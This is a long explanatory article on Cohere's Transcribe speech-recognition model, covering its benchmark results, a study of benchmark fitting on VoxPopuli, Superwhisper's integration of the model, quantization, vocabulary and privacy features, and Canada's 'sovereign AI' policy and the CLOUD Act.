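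Transcribe came fourth in the multilingual ranking, which covers German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. Its average error rate was 3.83%, compared with 4.81% for both Parakeet v3 and Whisper Large v3. These recordings are mostly people reading aloud, so the lower numbers don't mean that Transcribe is better at French than at English. In French, its error rate was 4.05%, compared with Parakeet's 5.42%. Portuguese was its weakest language, at 5.60%, and Whisper did better there, at 4.96%.

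Cohere claims that Transcribe matches or beats the best open model in each of its 13 languages other than English, on the tests that Cohere tracks. The leaderboard doesn't support this for German or Portuguese. Voxtral Small, an open model from the French company Mistral, did better in both, with error rates of 3.01% in German, against Transcribe's 3.84%, and 4.40% in Portuguese. But Voxtral Small has 24 billion parameters, twelve times as many as Transcribe, and is far too large for most laptops.

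### Human preferences

Cohere also had trained annotators compare pairs of transcripts, mainly for preserved meaning but also for correct names, proper formatting and the absence of invented text. According to a July roundup from the technology site MarkTechPost, reposted by gmagazine, annotators preferred Transcribe in 61% of English comparisons on average, in 64% against Whisper Large v3 and in 78% against Granite 4.0 1B.

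Cohere describes the human and automatic results as consistent. Transcribe came out ahead in both, but its rivals ranked differently. Granite nearly matched Transcribe on word errors but lost to it by the widest margin in the human preference test, while Whisper was two points behind on word errors and lost by much less. Formatting is a likely reason, since the annotators judged it and the leaderboard's scoring removes it. If so, the preference test is closer than the leaderboard to what a dictation user experiences.

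Cohere has disclosed little about how it ran the test, and describes the audio only as "real-world". It doesn't give a margin of error or say how many recordings and annotators it used, how it treated ties, or whether the annotators knew which model had produced which transcript. With 100 comparisons, a result of 61% would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the true figure could be close to 50%. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin would be 3 points.

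### How the leaderboard changed

Transcribe held first place for about five weeks. IBM then released Granite Speech 4.1 2B, with a reported average of 5.33%. By July 23, according to gmagazine, at least two newer models had even lower averages, including ARK-ASR-3B with 5.04%.

Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026), published on May 6, announced about 30 hours of new test recordings for the leaderboard that developers can't download. "Benchmaxxing" is slang for tuning a model to raise its test score without making it more useful. The data companies Appen and DataoceanAI supplied the recordings. About two-thirds of the audio is conversation and the rest is people reading aloud. The speakers have American, British, Canadian, Australian and Indian accents. Hugging Face publishes only averages over groups of recordings, so that developers can't tune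 a model to one accent or supplier.

The default ranking leaves out the private recordings, but visitors can switch them on. Doing so moves Zoom's model from fourth to first, gmagazine reports. That fits the calculation above, in which small changes to the test sets put Zoom ahead of Cohere. Wei Chu, a speech researcher, commented under the announcement that both suppliers of the private recordings also sell training data to the companies being ranked. Hugging Face had asked the suppliers not to sell these recordings, but it acknowledged that similar data could still help a model and gave this as one reason for excluding the private sets from the default average.

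By July the leaderboard had also stopped using TED-LIUM. Its talks are easy to transcribe, so removing them raises every model's average error rate. Transcribe's goes from 5.42% to 5.84%, and Granite 4.1's from 5.33% to 5.65%. Leaving TED-LIUM out of the March scores puts Zoom first, with 5.80%. TED-LIUM was also the only English set on the leaderboard whose licence was meant to discourage commercial developers from training on it.

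Two other averages for the March model don't fit either version. Superwhisper's July announcement gave 5.35%, and by December the figure was 6.26%. Dropping TED-LIUM explains neither figure. Leaving out any one of the original eight sets gives 6.02% at most, so the December figure must reflect a bigger change, such as several new test sets, corrected transcripts or different clean-up rules. Leaving out VoxPopuli would give 5.36%, close to Superwhisper's number, but the set missing in July was TED-LIUM. A small revision to the scoring could also have produced the 5.35%.

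The rise from 5.35% to 6.26% isn't evidence that the model got worse, because scores from different versions of the leaderboard can't be compared. For example, Transcribe's 5.42% looks only 0.4 points higher than ARK's 5.04%, but on the same seven sets the gap is 0.8 points.

### Learning the test's mistakes

A fixed set of recordings can mislead if a model has learned the set's quirks. In August, researchers at the voice AI company Hume tested 11 open models for this, including Transcribe. They looked for cases where a model's output matches the official transcript even though nothing in the audio supports the match (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*).

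VoxPopuli suited the purpose because its transcripts contain many mistakes. The researchers had four models transcribe each clip and flagged the places where all four outputs differed from the official text. They found 1,113 probable errors, affecting 40% of the clips and about 3% of the words. In a sample that people had checked, their corrections included 93% of the flagged errors. A model that transcribes only the audio should rarely make the same mistakes as the official transcript.

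*Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, a summary Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird wrote with Hugging Face, gives the example of a speaker in the European Parliament who begins with "Thank you, Mr President". The official transcript leaves out "Thank you", and so did six of the 11 models, including Transcribe. The researchers then had speech software say the same sentence in an imitation of that speaker's voice, and Transcribe still dropped the words. When the software imitated a speaker recorded in June 2026, after the models' training had ended, Transcribe included them. It could evidently recognize the phrase, but something about the original voice or recording led it to omit the words, as the official transcript does.

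In another clip, the speaker mentions one thousand six hundred amendments, but the official transcript gives the number as "1". Transcribe made the same mistake, writing "more than 1 amendments". Such an error would be serious in a dictated contract, though it seems to depend on the audio resembling the benchmark.

The researchers also silenced numbers in the recordings, and some of the strongest models still filled in the exact number in 30 to 40% of LibriSpeech examples. A third test used words with two spellings that are pronounced the same. VoxPopuli always uses "Mr" and LibriSpeech always uses "Mister", and some models matched each collection's spelling about 90% of the time.

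None of this proves that Cohere trained on the test recordings, and the company reports that it checked for overlap. A more ordinary explanation is that the training and test sets share speakers. In the version of VoxPopuli on Hugging Face's site, 40% of the speakers in the test set also appear in the dataset's training recordings. A model trained on those recordings could learn how the transcribers treated particular voices without being trained on a test clip, and a search for duplicate recordings wouldn't detect that.

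Models that showed the behaviour reproduced 18 to 30% of the flagged errors. With errors in about 3% of the words, that would lower a model's VoxPopuli error rate by roughly 0.5 to 0.9 points and its eight-set average by about 0.1, which is twice the lead that put Transcribe first. This is a rough estimate, and Lebryk and colleagues didn't test Zoom's closed model, which may behave the same way.

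The models mostly transcribed faithfully when the audio didn't resemble the benchmark. Users' dictation doesn't resemble it, so the finding is less worrying for them than for people who compare scores. Hugging Face has since added a "Benchmark fitting" tab to the leaderboard, which shows every model's results on two of the tests.

### The far-field leaderboard

A separate ranking covers speech recorded at a distance from the microphone. Treble Technologies (2026), an Icelandic company that makes acoustic simulation software, launched the Far Field ASR Leaderboard with Hugging Face on June 9. Superwhisper dates the launch to July in its announcement.

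Treble uses software to simulate speech in different rooms, adding echo, background noise and other people talking. *FFASR Leaderboard*, a page of notes on a personal website, lists nine conditions, four of which determine the ranking. One condition is clean speech with no echo, and *FFASR Leaderboard* describes the others by how much louder the speech is than the noise. In the easiest far-field condition, the speech is more than 14 decibels above the noise, which makes it more than 25 times as powerful. In the middle one, it is 8 to 12 decibels above. In the noisiest rooms, error rates are consistently several times as high as for the same speech recorded up close.

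Treble Technologies keeps its test recordings hidden and runs every model itself on a single Nvidia L4 processor, according to its *ASR leaderboard*. Transcribe came out more than two months before the leaderboard, so Cohere can't have tuned the March model to it. A far-field score is therefore better evidence of general ability than an average over public recordings that developers have been able to study for years.

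It is also a harder test of Transcribe's training. Cohere added background noise at levels that cover the range in Treble's rooms, but the company describes only non-speech noise and doesn't mention echo or competing voices. For dictation, the results matter most to people who use a laptop's built-in microphone in a busy room. Audio from a headset is much closer to the clean condition.

### Independent tests and dictation

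*Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI* (Chou, Foley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether noise-removal software helps with speech recorded inside MRI scanners. The researchers ran the March model, Transcribe, on these recordings, along with Qwen3-ASR and Whisper. Most of them work at universities, and none works for the makers of the three models. The table gives word error rates, in percent, before any of the noise-removal programs under study were applied.

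| Speakers | Cohere Transcribe | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Whisper Large v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One man, original scanner audio | 5.57 | 6.29 | 11.35 |
| The same man, standard processing | 6.05 | 4.33 | 6.09 |
| 10 adults reading sentences | 6.58 | 6.86 | 7.32 |
| 75 adults reading word lists and passages | 9.93 | 10.87 | 12.47 |
| 10 actors expressing emotions | 21.61 | 6.08 | 30.70 |
| 11 children aged 6 to 8 | 35.62 | 33.32 | 49.77 |

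Transcribe had the lowest error rate on three of the six sets, though its leads over Qwen3-ASR there are well within the margins of error. It beat Whisper on all six, as it does on the leaderboard. Surprisingly, it made more than three times as many errors as Qwen3-ASR on the actors' clips, and the margins don't overlap. Those clips last less than four seconds on average, while the other recordings of adults average 24 seconds or more. With so little speech and so much scanner noise, Transcribe's tendency to turn noise into words, which Whisper shares, may have added errors. The acted emotion could also be responsible. If short clips are the problem, that matters for dictation, since many messages last only a few seconds.

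Transcribe was also less accurate for people whose first language isn't English. In the group of 75 adults, its error rate was 11.64% for them and 8.96% for native speakers. This was the smallest gap of the three models.

Cleaning up the audio before transcription did not reliably reduce errors. One program, Denoiser, raised Transcribe's error rate on the original scanner audio from 5.57% to 7.77%, even though the cleaned audio scored higher on automatic quality measures. Denoiser works differently from the filtering that Cohere recommends, which leaves the speech itself unchanged. An app that runs general noise removal before Transcribe could make the transcripts worse.

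A system can also lower its word error rate by guessing at unclear words, even where leaving a visible gap would be safer, because some guesses will be right. A commenter made this point in a Hacker News discussion of Cohere's release. Guessing is riskiest with something like a postcode, because the surrounding words don't help and one wrong letter makes the whole postcode wrong.

Dictation falls somewhere between two kinds of speech on the leaderboard, audiobooks and meetings. It has one speaker near the microphone, as an audiobook does, but the speaker makes up sentences along the way, as people do in meetings. Transcribe gets about one word in 80 wrong on the clean audiobooks and about one in 12 wrong on the meetings. Neither kind of speech resembles a message full of colleagues' names and file names. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), another study from Hume, found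 that accents, emotion, noise and conversation expose failures that tests on clean speech miss.

Rankings can also change between kinds of audio. Whisper Large v3 is slightly more accurate than its Turbo version on the leaderboard, but it was clearly less accurate in Superwhisper's tests. The leaderboard gap between those two models is larger than the gap between Transcribe and Zoom's model, so the order of Transcribe and Zoom's model could change too. Transcribe's lead over Whisper is large enough and appears in enough different tests that it probably carries over to dictation. Its 0.9-point lead over Parakeet v3 is less certain to carry over, especially because the leaderboard score is for the full-size model and Superwhisper ships a compressed one.

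## July 2026: what the partnership added to Superwhisper

A user requested Transcribe on Superwhisper's feedback board on April 8, less than two weeks after Cohere released it. In the post, *Local transcription using cohere-transcribe-03-2026*, the user said they relied on Parakeet for local dictation and wanted a model that was more accurate and also faster on long recordings. When Superwhisper later tested both models on an Apple M4, Transcribe made fewer errors but ran at about a fifth of Parakeet's speed.

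The Apache 2.0 licence let any app add the model without asking Cohere, and two small apps did so before the end of March. hyprwhspr, a Linux dictation tool, added it in a release that praised its speed. FluidVoice, a Mac app, said it was the first transcription app to include the model and that it could transcribe a 40-minute recording in about a minute. In a later release, FluidVoice called Transcribe very accurate with punctuation and numbers but "a little slower", and noted that users had to select the language themselves.

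Superwhisper announced its partnership with Cohere on July 28, and BetaKit reported it the next day. Superwhisper's *Changelog* (2026) dates version 2.17.0, the first in which the model was generally available, to July 29. Neither the announcement nor BetaKit's report mentions a payment, exclusive rights or an end date.

The licence already covered the model itself, so the partnership must have added something else, which was partly promotion. Superwhisper put Transcribe at the top of its model library and told users to choose it for on-device dictation in any of the 14 languages it supports. James also called Superwhisper "the most popular dictation app", although BetaKit named Wispr Flow as the market leader.

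The partnership also gives Superwhisper access to Cohere's business customers. Superwhisper's Nico DiPlacido told BetaKit that the app will connect to Cohere's workplace deployments and draw on a user's work data when writing a dictated email. For example, someone could dictate a reply about a contract without looking up its date. Cohere's main workplace product is North, a platform for AI agents that work with a company's own documents and software. Cohere had already said in BetaKit's *Q&A* about the model's release that it planned to bring Transcribe into North.

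The changelog lists no link to North in any release up to November 27, although Superwhisper added links to several other companies' agents in the same months. A link to North would give Superwhisper something that the licence doesn't.

### Which model is the default?

According to BetaKit, Transcribe will eventually replace Parakeet as Superwhisper's baseline local model. James wrote that Parakeet "stays the default download only because it covers more languages". Both can be true if BetaKit was describing a plan and James was describing the app as it stood that week.

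Superwhisper lists 24 languages for the multilingual Parakeet and 14 for Transcribe. Parakeet's languages are all European, while Transcribe also handles Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese. Parakeet's other advantages as a default are that its download is less than half the size of Transcribe's and that it runs on some computers Transcribe doesn't support.

Three weeks later, DiPlacido (2026), in *Introducing the S1 family of models*, listed "new defaults for dictation". For offline use, Superwhisper now recommended Transcribe together with S1-mini, a small language model of its own that tidies the transcript. For cloud use, it recommended two other new models, S1-Voice for transcription and S1-Language for rewriting. The next day's release changed the app's default modes and models, but the changelog doesn't name them. ("Mode" is Superwhisper's word for a saved combination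 of models and settings, such as one for messages and another for email.)

On October 20, Superwhisper moved the default for new modes to a cloud model, S1-Voice, wherever cloud models are allowed. According to its *Quickstart*, new Mac users also start with a Message mode that uses cloud models. On Windows, users pick a transcription model in a setup wizard, but Superwhisper doesn't say which one is preselected.

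So by December, new Mac users started with neither Parakeet nor Transcribe. But Transcribe had become Superwhisper's main recommendation among local models. *Choose a model and create your first mode* calls it "our first pick for on-device" and suggests Parakeet for people who dictate in several languages. An earlier version of *Sensitive Data Best Practices*, Superwhisper's advice for confidential work, recommended starting with Whisper Large v3 Turbo and using Parakeet on machines with no network connection. The current version recommends Transcribe.

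### The 1.3 GB version

Cohere's model takes up about 4 GB at 16 bits per parameter, while Superwhisper's download is 1.3 GB. Dividing the download by the number of parameters gives the average storage for each one:

1.3 billion bytes × 8 bits / 2 billion parameters ≈ 5.2 bits

Superwhisper calls this a 4-bit version and runs it on Macs with MLX, Apple's software library for machine learning on its own chips. The extra 1.2 bits are what one would expect from how quantization works. The software splits the parameters into small groups and finds the lowest and highest value in each. Four bits can represent 16 different levels, so it spaces 16 levels evenly across that range and replaces every parameter (w) with the number of the nearest level (q):

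q = round((w − lowest) / step)

restored w = lowest + q × step

If the values in a group run from −0.8 to 0.7, the 16 levels are 0.1 apart. A parameter of 0.234 becomes level 10, which the software later reads as 0.2. With 8 bits there would be 256 levels, and the software would read the same parameter as 0.235.

The software also has to store the lowest value and the step for every group. MLX normally groups 64 parameters together and uses 16 bits for each of these two numbers, which adds half a bit per parameter and brings the total to about 1.1 GB. The remaining 0.2 GB may be parts of the model that Superwhisper left at higher precision, a common precaution for layers sensitive to rounding, but it hasn't published these details.

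OpenASR's *Cohere Transcribe 03-2026*, a set of versions of the model converted for a different program, shows how much memory quantization saves. The speeds in the table are for the graphics processor of Apple's M1 chip from 2020.

| Version | File size | Peak memory | RTFx, Apple M1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4.14 GB | 5.12 GB | 9 |
| 8-bit | 2.42 GB | 3.42 GB | 9 |
| 4-bit | 1.51 GB | 2.49 GB | 10 |

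The 4-bit version needs about half the memory of the 16-bit one but is hardly faster. All three versions gave the same transcript of an 11-second clip, but this is weak evidence that quantization doesn't reduce accuracy. A clip that long has perhaps 25 words, so even if quantization changed one word in 50, the transcript would be unchanged about 60% of the time. OpenASR recommends the 8-bit version for most users.

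Superwhisper has published much more extensive results for its own build. Superwhisper's *Speech to text benchmarks* (2026) explains that the company plays each test clip through the real app, so the results include the compression and settings that customers get. Superwhisper reports these error rates for Transcribe on an Apple M4:

| Dataset | Speech | WER |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech other | Noisier audiobooks | 2.2% |
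| Common Voice, Australian | Volunteers reading sentences | 2.8% |
| Loquacious | Long conversational recordings | 5.2% |
| AMI | Meetings | 7.4% |
| Earnings-22 | Company earnings calls | 8.0% |
| Phonetic vocabulary | Names that sound like common words | 8.9% |
| Earnings-22 with vocabulary | Earnings calls, with names supplied to the app | 13.8% |
| Common Voice, spontaneous | Unscripted speech | 18.5% |
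| Average | | 8.4% |

On the Open ASR Leaderboard, the full-size Transcribe led Parakeet v3 by 0.9 points, and compression could have reduced that lead. In Superwhisper's tests, the compressed version leads by 2.3 points, with an error rate of 8.4% to Parakeet's 10.7%. That would mean three or four fewer errors in a 150-word email. Superwhisper ran the tests itself, but it sells access to both models and had no obvious reason to favour Cohere's when it designed the benchmark. Several cloud models also scored better than Transcribe. James described Transcribe as "going head to head" with ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, which had an error rate of 7.5% on the same recordings.

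The accuracy lost to compression is still unknown. On the three datasets that also appear on the leaderboard, Superwhisper's 4-bit version has lower error rates than Cohere reports for the full model, including 8.0% instead of 10.84% on the earnings calls. Compression is very unlikely to have improved the model that much, so the clips or the scoring probably differ. Measuring the loss would require testing both versions on the same recordings, and Superwhisper has published no results for the 16-bit version.

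The worst result, 18.5%, is for the unscripted speech, which resembles dictation more than audiobooks do. Some of the errors may arise because Superwhisper has automatically removed fillers such as "um" since March. A test that compares the output with a word-for-word transcript could count some of those fillers as missing words.

Transcribe is slower than Parakeet, but the difference is hard to notice in short messages. For clips of 8 to 15 seconds, the median wait for the text was 0.45 seconds on the M4 and 0.18 seconds on the more powerful M4 Max. DiPlacido gives 0.32 seconds for most short dictations with S1-Voice, Superwhisper's own cloud model, so a fast laptop can return the text sooner than the cloud model. Since August 6, the app has loaded Transcribe into memory as soon as a recording starts, so that the first message after a break doesn't take longer.

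### Computers and phones

On a Mac, Transcribe needs macOS 14 or later and Apple silicon, the chips Apple has used since 2020. Superwhisper hides the model on Intel Macs.

On Windows, the model runs on the graphics processor through Vulkan, a standard that most recent graphics hardware supports. Without Vulkan, the app falls back to the main processor, which Superwhisper describes as much slower. The company doesn't give a minimum memory requirement or any speed measurements for Windows. Laptops with ARM processors, such as Qualcomm's Snapdragon, can't run Transcribe in the app, and Parakeet is their only local option.

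Support for phones is less clear. BetaKit reported that the all-Canadian combination could run on "laptops or phones", and Superwhisper includes Transcribe in a table of models that run on a Mac, PC or iPhone. In the App Store, Superwhisper lists "Cohere Realtime" as a new feature in version 3.1 of its iPhone app, without identifying the model or specifying whether it runs on the phone. According to the company's documentation, Transcribe doesn't support real-time transcription.

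The memory figures suggest that only fairly recent phones could run the March model. OpenASR's 4-bit version needs 2.5 GB while running, and the phone's system and other apps need memory too. Superwhisper hasn't published a list of suitable phones or test results for them. It also has an Android app, but hasn't said that Transcribe runs on it.

### Getting names right

A general speech model is most likely to get colleagues' names, product names and technical terms wrong. Superwhisper lets users enter these words in a vocabulary list. James wrote that the company had paired Transcribe with a "vocabulary wrapper" that teaches the model these words, so that it "gets it right the first time".

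Superwhisper hasn't explained how the wrapper works. Dictation apps have several ways to steer a model towards particular words.

**Hints.** The app gives the model a list of words along with the audio. OpenWhispr's *Custom dictionary* describes this method, which suits Whisper because its decoder can read some text before it starts writing. If that text includes "Nico", the decoder is more likely to write "Nico". Superwhisper's *Vocabulary* describes Superwhisper's feature the same way. But Cohere documents only language and punctuation settings for Transcribe's prompt, so the feature probably works differently with this model.

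In **boosting**, the app raises the probability of listed words as the model generates text. For instance, if the model gives "Nicole" a probability of 0.6 and "Nico" 0.3, and the app triples the score of every listed name, "Nico" is chosen because its score rises to 0.9. evoglyph's *How vocabulary boosting works*, the documentation for a small dictation app, describes a related technique that looks for stretches of speech that sound like a listed term. For example, the app can turn "grumpy C" into gRPC, the name of a software protocol. Transcribe's decoder also calculates a probability for every token, so an app could do something similar with it.

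In the correction method, the app searches the finished text for words that look or sound like a listed term and replaces them with that term. VoiceInk's *Vocabulary* describes a version that runs on the user's computer. The method works with any speech model.

The word "wrapper" suggests something built around the model, which would fit boosting or correction. Both methods can introduce mistakes. An app that favors "Nico" too strongly will sometimes write it when the speaker said "Nicole".

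Superwhisper's own tests show how often the feature succeeds. One uses earnings calls and gives the app the company and product names in advance. The other uses sentences built around names that sound like ordinary words. Recall is the share of the listed terms spoken in the recordings that the app wrote correctly. Precision is the share of the listed terms in the app's output that belonged there. Superwhisper doesn't publish precision, but it can be calculated from recall (R) and the F-score (F), assuming the company uses the standard formula:

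P = F × R / (2R − F)

| Test | Computer and date | Recall | F-score | Precision (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings calls | M4 Max, July 31 | 82.4% | 89.1% | 97% |
| Earnings calls | M4, August 2 | 69.1% | 81.3% | 99% |
| Sound-alike names | M4 Max, July 31 | 77.1% | 79.4% | 82% |
| Sound-alike names | M4, August 2 | 68.6% | 72.7% | 77% |

On the M4, the app missed about three in ten of the terms it was given, which contradicts James's claim. Even the better run missed about one in five. On the sound-alike names, roughly a fifth of the listed terms the app wrote were wrong.

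A faster chip shouldn't change which words a model writes, so the gap between the two computers probably comes from a change to the software or the test in those two days. If Superwhisper made its vocabulary feature more cautious, for instance, the app would miss more names but insert fewer wrong ones. That would fit the results for the earnings calls but not for the sound-alike names, where precision also fell.

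Other systems also miss names. On the sound-alike test, Superwhisper (2026) reports the same 68.6% recall for a large Whisper model. In the overall results, recall was 62.5% for Wispr Flow, 83.3% for S1-Voice and 91.0% for Scribe v2. The cloud models' advantage in name recall is larger than their advantage in overall error rate, which matters to someone who dictates a lot of names.

Superwhisper advises users to keep the vocabulary list short. Too many words can confuse the model, foreign words can interfere with language detection, and the list can also affect punctuation. For recurring errors, the company recommends replacements, which are fixed rules that the app applies after transcription. If Transcribe keeps writing "Post Gress", a user can have the app change it to "Postgres" every time. Replacements also work for email addresses and symbols. They apply regardless of context, so a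 rule that changes "Nicole" to "Nico" for one person would also change the name of anyone else called Nicole.

### Language and silence

Transcribe can't identify the language of a recording, so an app has to supply it. Superwhisper added automatic language detection for the model on August 4, a week after the announcement, and improved the app's language detection in two later releases. Superwhisper hasn't said how the detection works, but it could use a separate small model to analyze the start of the recording. If the detection is wrong, Transcribe gets the wrong language in its prompt.

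Superwhisper warns that with automatic language detection, speech in another language sometimes comes out as English. Its most reliable fix is to choose a fixed language, with one mode for each language the user speaks. For people who mix languages in one dictation, the company suggests adding a phrase to the vocabulary list, such as the Spanish for "and it can also include words in Spanish". It says this works with every voice model except Parakeet and Deepgram's Nova, so it would work with Transcribe. This is doubtful because the method depends on the model receiving the phrase before it transcribes, and Cohere documents no way to give Transcribe such text.

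Transcribe also tends to turn background noise into words when no one is speaking, and Cohere leaves that problem to the app. Superwhisper already had a silence removal setting, which an older version of its help pages recommended for preventing invented and repeated text, but it was off by default when Transcribe arrived. On August 6, the app began to skip short recordings that contained no speech, and on September 3 Superwhisper turned silence removal on for everyone. Early users of Transcribe therefore had about five weeks without the kind of filter that Cohere recommends, unless they turned it on themselves. Superwhisper hasn't published tests of how often Transcribe invents text with the filter on.

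### What leaves the device

James wrote that Transcribe "never sends your audio anywhere". This is true of the model, which is a file on the user's computer. However, Superwhisper's optional rewriting step uses a second model, and users can choose a local or cloud model for each step.

| Setup | Dictation data sent to a server |
|---|---|
| Transcribe without rewriting | None |
| Transcribe and S1-mini | None |
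| Transcribe and a cloud language model | The transcript and any context the user has switched on |
| S1-Voice without rewriting | The audio and the vocabulary list |
| S1-Voice and S1-Language | The audio, the vocabulary list, the transcript and any context |

"Context" here means extra material that helps the language model write a suitable text. Superwhisper offers three kinds: details of the application in use, text the user has copied, and text the user has selected. A cloud model can use this material only if the app sends it. Someone who answers a confidential email with Transcribe and a cloud language model could therefore keep the recording on the laptop but send the reply and part of the original email to the cloud.

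S1-mini made it easier to avoid this. It removes fillers, formats lists and emails, and keeps only the corrected version when speakers correct themselves. It has 0.6 billion parameters and is a 462 MB download, much smaller than the app's general-purpose local models, such as Llama 3 at 4.9 GB. Superwhisper had offered S1-mini as an experimental feature since June and released it fully on August 19, three weeks after Transcribe. Superwhisper now says that offline formatting requires S1-mini and works in the Message and Mail modes.

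A rewriting model can also add errors. DiPlacido reports that in Superwhisper's tests, S1-mini produced the exact email address in 92% of cases, so about one address in 12 was wrong. People who want Transcribe's unedited output can use the Voice to Text mode, which doesn't use a language model.

Superwhisper says its agreements with outside providers of cloud models forbid them to keep any of the data. Users can instead connect their own account with a provider, and that provider's terms then apply. None of these promises covers the app or website that receives the finished text. If someone dictates into ChatGPT's website, OpenAI receives the text under its ordinary consumer terms, even if Transcribe produced it locally.

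The vocabulary list also needs care, since it may contain the names of clients or patients. Superwhisper previously said that the app never sent the list to cloud providers, but now says that cloud voice models receive it. With Transcribe, the list stays on the device unless the user turns on Filesync, which copies settings between computers. Superwhisper says Filesync sends modes, vocabulary and settings through its servers, but not recordings or transcripts. Business administrators can also choose to collect usage statistics.

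Superwhisper describes local processing less carefully in its marketing than in its documentation. In late 2026, new Mac users have to choose a local model to keep everything on the device, because the first mode uses cloud models and sends recordings to a server. Yet Superwhisper's page about offline transcription says of local processing, "This isn't a setting you switch on." Transcribe has made the local option more accurate than it was before July.

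### The commercial reasons

Cohere offers Transcribe for free, but using it in Superwhisper requires the paid Pro plan. In August, Superwhisper included all its local Whisper models on the Mac in the free plan. Those models had error rates of 10.9% or more in the company's tests, so Transcribe is a reason to upgrade for people who want to keep their audio on the device. In the same release, Superwhisper changed its free trial of Pro from 15 minutes to 3,000 words, or about 20 minutes of speech.

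The larger reason is probably business customers, who account for 40 percent of revenue, up from 20 percent or less. BetaKit doesn't give total revenue or date the earlier figure, so the change could reflect fast growth in business sales, weaker sales to individuals or both.

Some of these customers don't allow employees to send recordings to an outside server. Superwhisper lets their administrators turn off its cloud models for the whole company, leaving only local models and any that the company has approved and connected itself. This makes the quality of the best local model very important, and in Superwhisper's tests Transcribe made about a fifth fewer errors than Parakeet. The app also introduces Cohere's model to people who may never have used its other products, some of whom work at companies that might buy North.

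The planned connection to North would complicate the privacy argument, because North would have to receive at least part of what the user dictated to look up work data. Cohere lets customers run its models on their own servers, so the text could stay within the company, but it would leave the user's laptop.

In July, DiPlacido also described plans for a larger version of Superwhisper's meeting feature that would compete with note-taking apps such as Granola and Fellow.ai but run locally. It arrived on the Mac on October 15 as the main feature of version 3.0. The app records a call, transcribes it, labels the speakers and writes a summary. It always labels speakers on the device, but can use local or cloud models for transcription and summaries. If a user shares a summary by link, Superwhisper uploads the text, title and date and keeps them for 30 days.

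Transcribe has two limits that matter more for meetings than for short messages. It doesn't label speakers, so the app has to do that separately, and it can process only 35 seconds of audio at a time. An update on October 20 made Transcribe faster and improved how the app uses it for long recordings. In November, Superwhisper began letting customers import old meetings from Granola, Otter and Wispr Flow, so that they could switch without losing their notes.

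## The claim of an all-Canadian product

Superwhisper promised "a fully Canadian, sovereign stack end to end" in its announcement, meaning that every layer of the product's technology would be Canadian. BetaKit reported a narrower claim, that data wouldn't go to a foreign-owned cloud because the app and the model can run on the user's own laptop or phone. James also called sovereign tools a key way to raise Canadian business adoption of AI from 12% to 60%, the national AI strategy's goal for 2034.

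### The policy behind the claim

On August 19, 2025, seven months before Transcribe came out, the federal government signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere. The Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) lists its purposes as exploring uses of AI across the public service and building Canada's commercial ability to use and export the technology. The release announces no purchase and gives no value for the agreement. Joël Lightbound, the procurement minister, described it as a chance to explore how "sovereign AI" could improve public services and protect the country's digital sovereignty.

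The national strategy, *AI for All*, followed on June 4, 2026 (Osler, *What Canada’s ambitious AI strategy means for business*, 2026). The strategy profiles Cohere as one of two Canadian organisations at the frontier of AI, alongside LawZero, a non-profit safety lab. The government promises to act as an "anchor customer" for Canadian AI companies, placing large early orders that help them win other buyers. It also plans a C$500 million fund that can buy shares in these companies.

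*'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government agreed in October to invest up to US$1.14 billion in Cohere. Ottawa is therefore a prospective customer of Cohere, its promoter abroad and one of its investors, so ministers are not neutral judges when they call the company sovereign.

### The 60% goal

James quotes the goal correctly. The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists a rise in business adoption "from 12 percent today to 60 percent by 2034" among its outcomes. "Today" is imprecise, because the 12% is Statistics Canada's figure for businesses that used AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Another 14.5% figure covers businesses that planned to do so by mid-2026. To reach 60% in nine years, adoption has to rise by an average of 5.3 percentage points a year, about twice the increase businesses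 planned for the first year.

The target is also worded differently from the baseline, which counts businesses that use AI to produce goods or services. The strategy's chapter on adoption says that 60% of businesses "will have adopted AI tools", which is a lower bar. A company whose staff dictate their emails might meet only the lower one. Nearly half the owners of small and medium-sized businesses have already experimented with generative AI, so a generous definition of adoption would bring the goal much closer without any change in what businesses do.

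The strategy gives less support to James's argument that sovereign tools will drive adoption. Of the businesses that don't use AI, 78% told Statistics Canada that they don't see how it would benefit their goods or services. Others face high costs, lack expertise or don't know where to start, and the government's main remedies are financing and advice. The strategy does argue that Canadians will trust AI systems more if Canada governs them, and Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems in a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne. The argument is plausible, but the strategy doesn't estimate how many businesses haven't adopted AI because the available tools are foreign.

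### Three meanings of sovereignty

Fortune (2026) lists several aims that governments group under "sovereign AI": local companies building their own models, local infrastructure, control of data, and alignment with national priorities. For a dictation app, these aims reduce to three questions: where the software processes the data, whose laws apply to that data, and who owns and maintains the technology.

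A product can have one kind of sovereignty without the others. An American company's data centre in Montréal keeps data in Canada but leaves it open to American legal demands. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, running on a laptop in Halifax, processes everything in Canada, although its developers work for a Chinese company. The national strategy calls for all three kinds of sovereignty in important infrastructure, with systems under Canadian control and Canadian law that no foreign government can restrict or withdraw.

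### What the CLOUD Act allows

Canadian arguments about foreign law mostly concern the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act), which the US Congress passed in 2018. Its central provision, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *18 U.S.C. § 2713*, applies to providers of electronic communication services, such as email, and remote computing services, such as online storage. If American authorities have a valid order for a customer's data, the provider must preserve or disclose any of that data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if it is stored outside the United States.

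*Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (Swire, 2020) explains that US authorities' power to demand data depends on whether the provider controls it, not on where it is stored. Storing data in Canada therefore doesn't protect it if the provider is subject to US jurisdiction, and a Canadian company that does business in the United States may be. The authorities still need the order that American law requires, which for the content of messages is generally a warrant from a judge, but they don't need a Canadian judge's approval.

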